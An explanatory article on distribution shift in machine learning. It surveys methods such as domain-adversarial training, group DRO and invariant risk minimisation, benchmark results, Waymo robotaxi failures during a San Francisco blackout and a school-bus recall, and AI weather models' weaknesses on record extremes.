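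Any guarantee that a model will work under new conditions has to assume something about how they relate to the old ones, and the available data cannot confirm that assumption. Even a few labelled examples from the new conditions help. Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2009 how to choose a classifier by a weighted average of its errors on old and new data, with the weight depending on how much the two differ and on the size of each sample. A hospital does something similar when it retrains an imported model on data from some of its own patients.

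### Domain-adversarial training

The bound suggests a strategy, which is to make d small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a network with three parts to do this. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of internal numbers. A label predictor uses those numbers for the actual task, and a domain classifier uses them to tell whether the example came from the source or the target. Training works on the quantity

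(label error on the source) − k × (error of the domain classifier)

where k is a weight that the researcher chooses. The extractor and the label predictor change so as to lower this quantity, and the domain classifier changes so as to raise it. In practice a "gradient reversal" step flips the sign of the correction that passes from the domain classifier back to the extractor. The extractor then learns features that are useful for the task but carry little information about where the example came from. The method needs unlabelled examples from the target.

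The gains on Amazon product reviews were small and uneven. A network trained with the method on DVD reviews and tested on electronics reviews correctly classified 75.4% as favourable or unfavourable, compared with 73.2% for an ordinary network. When the two were trained on book reviews instead, the ordinary network did better, with 74.7% against 73.3%.

Applying this approach to the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH would remove the marks that identify each hospital, but could also do harm. If the features ended up with exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that used them would flag the same share of images at both. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 percentage points. Training would have reduced d to zero but increased λ.

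### Worst-group optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the examples, so a rare kind of example has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the examples into groups and minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested distributionally robust training on photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird type and background on which it did worst.

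Group DRO alone raised accuracy in the worst group to 76.9%. On a second task, telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. This is because a large network can fit every training example perfectly by memorising it, as it did with the 56 atypical birds in the first task. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst, which leaves nothing to minimise.

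Stopping the training early prevents this memorisation. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group of birds and 88.3% on the worst group of faces, while average accuracy fell by three or four percentage points. Early stopping without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7% for birds and 25.0% for faces.

This is a large improvement, but someone had to know in advance that backgrounds were the problem and label the background of every training image. The method also protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups it was given, so it doesn't cover images such as a bird in an aviary, which belong to none of those groups.

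### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more ambitious method, known as IRM. The paper starts with the problem of telling cows from camels when most of the cows are pictured in green pastures. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures are on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies by country, but the link between cows and their shape does not. Researchers usually shuffle all their pictures together before training, which discards this information.

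A small numerical example in the paper shows what "does not vary" means. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, which is X₁ plus some noise, and Y in turn causes X₂, as a collapsed lung leads to a chest tube. X₁ and the noise each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best prediction of Y from X₁ multiplies X₁ by exactly 1 in both environments. The best multiplier for X₂ is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, and this small difference is the sign that X₂ is unsafe to rely on.

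The full method looks for a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w that uses it:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Solving this directly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + k · ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

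The penalty is large if scaling the model's output up or down slightly would reduce the loss in some environment, and zero if it would not reduce the loss in any environment.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was tested on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can't give more than 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, because it relied mostly on colour. A network trained with IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below one that saw only grey images (73.0% in the test).

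In their work on invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments carries over to all other environments. They had no such proof for neural networks. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which IRM selects a predictor that is invariant but does worse than another in new conditions. It adds that a truly invariant predictor may not look invariant in a finite sample.

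### The benchmarks of 2020

By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, and each paper used its own networks, data and way of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods on the same test, DomainBed. It uses seven image collections, each divided into domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained each network on all but one of a collection's domains and tested it on the one left out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and trained 45,900 networks in total.

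The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. "Fair choice" means the researchers chose the settings using held-out images from the training domains. "Oracle choice" means they used images from the test domain, which nobody preparing for unknown conditions would have.

| Method | All seven collections, fair choice | All seven collections, oracle choice | Coloured MNIST, fair choice | Coloured MNIST, oracle choice |
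|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping and altering colours. They note that the other methods might also benefit from these techniques.

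In the Coloured MNIST columns, IRM is almost 12 points ahead of ordinary training with the oracle, but only level with it under the fair choice. (Each colour environment takes a turn as the test here, so these figures are not comparable with the 17.1% above.) Under the fair choice, the researcher discards the settings that make IRM ignore colour, because they score worse on held-out images from the training domains, where colour still predicts the label.

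*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) objects that misleading correlations in DomainBed's validation images lead to a poor choice of model, so the benchmark may understate what the methods can do. This is a fair criticism of the scores, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose a model before the new conditions arrive. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete. They also question whether a network that has seen only realistic photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, when the easy solution is to collect some cartoons.

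*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a second benchmark from the same year, gathered data sets with shifts that arise in practice, on subjects such as wildlife, satellite images and tumours. The tumour set, Camelyon17, tests whether a network can tell if a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains cancer. Networks trained in the ordinary way were right about 93% of the time on held-out patches from the slides they had trained on, and about 70% of the time on slides from another hospital. Networks trained with IRM or group DRO did no better.

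These results come from the image networks of their time, but they showed that a method's success in an experiment designed by its inventors was weak evidence that it would succeed elsewhere.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on ordinary test data and on shifted data. On a plot of one accuracy against the other, the models lay close to a line. The pattern held across models that differed in design, settings, amount of training data and length of training, and across common photograph collections, satellite images and wildlife camera images.

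A model on the line still loses accuracy when conditions change, but the loss is predictable from its accuracy in the old conditions. The surest way to raise accuracy in the new conditions is to raise it in the old ones. This fits the DomainBed results, where techniques for raising ordinary accuracy also raised accuracy on unseen domains.

A developer comparing models that range from poor to excellent can use the correlation between accuracy in ordinary and changed conditions to judge which will probably cope better with change, but not to choose between two equally good copies. This is consistent with the results of D'Amour and colleagues. Their fifty image classifiers were all within a fraction of a point of one another in ordinary accuracy, which barely predicted how they would rank on pixelated photographs. The correlation was also weaker for some artificial distortions of images and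 for the tumour slides in Camelyon17, so a hospital has less reason than a satellite company to rely on it.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with input features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. They add that shortcuts can have the same effect when models learn them in place of more complicated features. Coloured MNIST has both wrong labels and a shortcut, and there the network that scored 87.4% in training did far worse in the test than the one that scored 70.8%.

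### Why CLIP rose above the line

OpenAI's CLIP lost much less accuracy than a standard network when tested on sketches instead of photographs. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions, gathered from the web, and can sort images into categories described in words without further training. Radford and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that CLIP and a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were both about 76% accurate on ImageNet's own test. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP was about 60% accurate and the standard network about 25%.

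CLIP differed from earlier networks in its use of captions, its training objective, and the quantity and kind of its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these differences separately. Captions, the objective and the size of the training set did not explain CLIP's greater robustness, but replacing ImageNet's images with a different collection changed robustness substantially. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause as an open question, though it agreed that comparisons made sense only when the training data were the same.

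If the data explain CLIP's success, it may not have generalised at all. The web is full of sketches, so a sketch that is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet may be familiar to CLIP. Two studies tested this by removing such images from LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, and training again.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the images most similar to the test images from CLIP's training data, until the rest were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training photographs are. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed whole styles instead, and found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on drawings and other renditions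 depended on having seen images in that style.

The two results are compatible. The training data in the first study still included many sketches, but none that closely matched a test image. It seems that CLIP can recognise a sketch of a violin without having trained on a very similar one, but that it needs to have trained on some sketches. The distinction hardly matters for most users, and adding the missing kind of example to the training data works very well when somebody can find it, as it did for the displaced coins in CoinRun. But the distinction matters a good deal when a change has no examples anywhere, because that remedy is then unavailable.

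### Language models and unfamiliar input

It is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar to today's large language models, because developers often do not disclose the training data and they train the models in stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that an oddly formatted programming question may resemble the web pages of the first stage but nothing in the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions.

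Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem by first training a small language model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that any typo would be new to it. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. As they added typos to the stories, more features became active, up to nearly 30% more when every word contained one. From this they built a score for how unfamiliar an input is:

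(reconstruction error) / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first part measures how poorly the autoencoder reproduces the model's activity, relative to a typical error s. In the second, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and pᵢ is how often it was active in the training data, so rare features raise the score most. The score can also guide training. Fine-tuning the small model on high-scoring examples gave a final loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth.

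Typos also lower the accuracy of models that must have seen millions of them in training. Suresh and colleagues put one wrong character into 5% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than today's best. With typos in 75% of words, GPT-4o mini still scored 68.8%, so the first 5% lowered its accuracy more than the next 70%.

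GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. A detector that uses only inputs also cannot detect concept shifts, in which the correct answer changes but the input does not. For example, a question about Lionel Messi's club reads the same before and after a transfer, so the detector's score would not rise.

Once a system has detected a shift, it can try test-time adaptation, in which the model adjusts some of its parameters using new inputs as they arrive. For example, it can treat its own confident answers as labels, though if those answers are wrong, it trains on its mistakes. Yang and colleagues list this kind of training among the current responses to shift, along with looking up documents and editing individual facts in a model. But a model that adapts to unlabelled inputs has the same information as the algorithms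 in the impossibility theorems, so it can have no general guarantee either.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue, in a position paper with no measurements of its own, that adjusting the model is often the wrong response. They define a "parameter coverage ceiling" as the set of inputs that some feasible adjustment of the model's parameters could handle to a given accuracy. They place two kinds of question beyond it. One depends on information that is neither in the model nor in its inputs, such as yesterday's news or a private file. The other needs exact calculation, such as the product of two very long numbers. An AI agent could instead search for the news and use a calculator.

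The proposed system works in a loop. It identifies how an input is unfamiliar, chooses a response, acts, and checks the result, starting again if the check fails. Possible responses include retrieving documents, running a tool, splitting up the problem, declining to answer, and asking a person.

The formal result behind this is weak. It is only that adding outside resources can't reduce the range of questions a system can handle and may expand it, which Wang and colleagues themselves call "tautological by design". The practical case is stronger, because a search engine can supply missing facts that no amount of retraining on old data could. The argument is weakest at the first and last steps of the loop, because the diagnosis depends on the kind of detector that misses a concept shift, and the check needs something reliable to compare the answer with. After a structural change, there may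 be no document to retrieve, since nobody has yet recorded what happens under the new mechanism. An agent would then have to run an experiment or wait for results.

Declining to answer and asking a person also take time. A clinician with an unusual case can often wait for a second opinion, but a self-driving car in moving traffic may have only a second or two, and stopping in the road can be dangerous.

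## Driverless taxis in situations their developers had not prepared for

One driverless taxi that stops to wait for advice does little harm. But on the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco made many taxis stop and wait, and some of them blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

The taxis belonged to Waymo, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns. Software with learned parts drives each car, recognising objects and predicting how other road users will move. Engineers add rules for particular situations, such as a broken traffic light. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that when the software can't determine what to do, the car contacts a remote worker, who gives advice but does not take control. A bystander may not be able to tell whether a fault lies in the learned software, the rules or the remote support, but each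 needs a different repair.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when the service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

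Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. According to Waymo's filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (2026), some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than normal, and replies slowed down. Because a car waits until somebody answers, some stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

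Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stopped a total of 1,593 times for at least two minutes. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops may have had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total is not a count of failures at dark traffic lights.

City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

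A support team can quickly fall behind when requests arrive faster than it can answer them. Suppose it can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, most cars get a prompt reply. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach anyone. Stationary cars can also block each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, this happened with some robotaxis, and it is hard to untangle if the system treats each car as independent.

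Dark traffic lights were familiar, and the software had a rule for them, but it was new for hundreds of cars to encounter them for hours while depending on the same support team. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A small team can serve a large fleet if requests come at scattered times, but during a power cut many come at once.

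Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no apparent failure in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The evidence mostly supports him. Still, the cars requested confirmation because their software was uncertain about dark junctions, and more confident software would have needed less help.

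Waymo now gets an automatic alert when its cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, a company manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent another backlog of requests, but it also removes a human check that might have caught a mistake at these junctions.

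The hotline had to be fixed separately. City dispatchers had already struggled to get through during an emergency in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes and brought no effective response. From July 2026, a state law required companies to connect emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

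### School buses and a software update

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. The situation was common, and the software already had rules for it.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. An older feature kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a waiting taxi as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made the taxi move.

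The buses and the older feature had not changed, but the feature was now receiving different predictions, so the distribution shift took place inside the car's own software. Even a better predictor can cause a failure if a rule elsewhere in the software depends on how the old one behaved. Tests of the predictor alone could easily miss this.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations (traffic tickets) and no collisions linked to the fault. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quoted the Austin school district saying Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. According to NHTSA, the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

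The cause was different in Austin on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car's software correctly stopped for a school bus but a remote worker's wrong answer led the car to drive on. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the car sent the worker, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

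On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The review covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding of fault, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The update may have fixed the fault described in the recall while cars kept passing buses for other reasons, such as the wrong answer in Austin. NHTSA is now trying to identify those reasons.

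### How many miles it takes to meet a rare event

Suppose an event happens on average once every M miles, independently of what happened before. The chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is

1 − e^(−m/M)

For a 95% chance, m must be about 3M. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel.

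| Event happens once every | Miles needed for a 95% chance of meeting it | Time at 2 million miles a week | Chance of meeting it in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 1.5 weeks | almost 100% |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 3 years | 93% |
| 1 billion miles | 3 billion | 29 years | 24% |

These distances are enough for only one example. Collecting a hundred examples of an event that happens once in 100 million miles would take about ten billion miles.

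Unusual conditions can also occur together, which makes the problem worse. Suppose there are 100 such conditions, such as a traffic light that is out, a flooded lane or a street procession, and a car meets each one in one mile out of 10,000. If the conditions are independent, a particular pair occurs in the same mile once every 100 million miles on average. But there are 4,950 possible pairs, so a car would meet some pair about every 20,000 miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 100 pairs a week, but any particular pair only about once a year.

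Real conditions are often linked, so this calculation can also be far too optimistic. If ten traffic lights each failed independently for one hour in 10,000, all ten would be dark together for one hour in 10⁴⁰. But a fire at a substation can cut power to all ten at once.

Miles are also a poor measure of experience with a citywide event. The December outage gave Waymo many examples of cars at dark lights but only one example of a fleet in a large blackout. Twice as many cars would have driven twice as many miles, but they would still have experienced only one blackout and would have sent more requests to the support team. The city's transport agency therefore wants emergency planning requirements to grow with the size of a fleet.

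Driverless taxis keep encountering new combinations of circumstances in new places and at new events. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars meeting unexpected situations as the company expands across 15 American cities. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

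### Simulation and safe fallbacks

Developers can simulate a rare event instead of waiting for it. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles in each with a simulated Waymo car. According to Waymo, the simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

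Developers can simulate an event thousands of times with small changes, but they first have to choose the event. Records of human crashes contain no examples of a fleet waiting for its support team, because human drivers don't need one. Simulating one car at one dark junction probably wouldn't have revealed the San Francisco failure either. The developers would have had to simulate the whole fleet, the traffic and the people answering the cars' requests.

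Fallback rules are meant to cover situations that nobody simulated. The car may slow down, pull over, or stop and ask for help. These rules work only if the software detects that something is unusual, and stopping is safe only if the car isn't blocking anything important. The December outage showed that the fallback must also work when hundreds of cars use it at once.

A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. Waymo did this after finding that its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. That suggests the software had detected something about the water but responded wrongly, though NHTSA's recall notice does not distinguish between the learned software and the rules. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

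Such limits work only if they are imposed in time. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there during a storm on 18 November 2026, after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Flooding was therefore still a problem seven months after the April measures. The episode does not prove that those measures failed, because getting stuck on a city street is a different failure from driving into water at speed.

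In another recall, NHTSA described cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a repair. State regulators barred its cars from California's freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Such a ban prevents the failure, but it also reduces the service and keeps the company from gaining experience on those roads.

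### The safety record against human drivers

Waymo's fleet, in which these failures occurred, has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, according to a comparison the company publishes based on its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
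|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo cars were involved in about three crashes, while human drivers would have been involved in about 58 over the same distance. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

The human crash rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers. Waymo did the comparison itself, but it publishes the data, and its methods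 have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers of all human-driven cars.

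The comparison leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also says its cars have not driven far enough to test whether they are involved in fewer fatal crashes, considered separately from serious injuries.

The comparison counts only crashes, so it leaves out delayed ambulances and taxis that pass a school bus without hitting anyone. A rate per mile also weights each situation by how often it occurs, as average error does when a model is trained. One evening in one city therefore has almost no effect on the rate, even if the cars block a fire engine.

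## AI weather forecasts of storms and heat beyond the historical record

Researchers can test AI weather forecasts on rare events more thoroughly than they can test driverless taxis, because they have several decades of global weather records and can remove a whole class of storms from the training data.

Conventional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion and heating of the air. Most AI weather models contain no such equations. They learn from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and they produce longer forecasts by using each output as the next input. They usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

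AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most average scores. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*). But a once-a-decade storm hardly affects average scores.

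### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015, using five versions of the data and five random starting points for each.

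Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. In one version of the data, Sun and colleagues deleted every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, and a quarter of the data. In a control version, they deleted a quarter of the data at random but kept all the strong cyclones. In two further versions, they deleted strong cyclones from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

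They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5. They made 5,100 forecasts for each version of the data, using 51 slightly different starting conditions for every storm and copy.

| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| All, but a quarter of the other data deleted | Much the same |
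| None | Stalled near 980 hPa |
| None from the western Pacific, or none from the North Atlantic | Often below 970 hPa in that ocean, but less accurate than with all the data |

When trained without strong cyclones, the model predicted some strengthening on the first day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the real storm approached 988 hPa. If the forecast began when the storm's pressure was already below 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. No forecast realistically reached the lowest pressure observed. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. Deleting training data at random did not produce these errors, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

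In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. The model trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its central pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster would have seen nothing in the forecast to suggest that it was unreliable. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either, because this version was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, the paths of cyclones and the strength of weaker ones.

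The model's training data still contained many pressures below 980 hPa, from winter storms outside the tropics. It also contained tropical cyclones, but none with very low pressure. The two kinds of storm work differently. Winter storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on the heat released when water vapour condenses. Low pressure is also much more closely linked to strong wind in the tropics than further north and south.

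Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped much more. The model trained without western Pacific examples forecast strengthening in every storm tested there, and for three of 13 storms it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so the model could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

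They also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward force from low pressure in a tropical cyclone roughly balances the outward forces on the circling wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre. The model trained on all the data deviated from it about as much as the model trained without strong cyclones, yet forecast Category 5 storms far better. The deviation therefore doesn't explain why the second model failed, and constraining a model to satisfy the balance might not produce stronger storms.

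Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way. They tested only FourCastNet, partly because each copy took about a week to train on four powerful processors.

### The dispute over record heat, cold and wind

An approach that takes less work is to look for real weather that went beyond the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* for every land square on a global grid outside Antarctica. For each square and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records set in 2020 alone. A single heatwave can set many of these records because it covers many squares, and a mild January day can count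 as record heat because each month has its own record.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models mostly had smaller errors over the whole year, but HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), especially the shortest ones. The AI models predicted too few records and understated their size, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to how far the new record exceeded the old one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data.

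Two papers from October 2026 dispute the apparent conclusion that this is the stalled-cyclone problem on a global scale: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, and *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues. Both point out that the three AI models give a single value for each place and time. Training such a model to minimise squared error leads it to predict the average of the outcomes that could follow from present conditions, and even a perfect forecast of that average understates extremes.

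Suppose a city's record high is 41 °C, and the best available information leaves five equally likely temperatures for a coming day: 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C. The average is 40 °C. If a model always forecasts 40 in this situation, its errors cancel out over the long run. But on the days that break the record, the temperature is 42 or 44, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low on average. On the days that break the record by more than 2 degrees, it is 4 degrees too low.

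In general, let Z be the temperature, μ its average given the information available, and u a threshold that Z might or might not exceed. Then

E[μ − Z | Z > u] < 0

and raising u makes the expression more negative or leaves it unchanged. An underestimate that grows with the size of the record is therefore not enough to show that a model has a cap.

The argument does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. HRES forecasts one possible outcome instead of an average, so it will sometimes forecast a record. But if it picked one of the city's five temperatures at random, its forecasts on record-breaking days would still average 40 °C, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 4.2 degrees, compared with 3.2 degrees for a model that always forecast 40 °C.

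So HRES must have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that when records were broken in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's other forecasts in more than 80% of cases, whereas a randomly chosen forecast would be warmer in about half. HRES also uses a finer grid. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's analysis, which is its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast.

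Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and checked each model against both references. The table gives typical errors in two-day forecasts for records set in 2020 in the ERA5 data.

| Type of record | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against ECMWF's analysis | GraphCast against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
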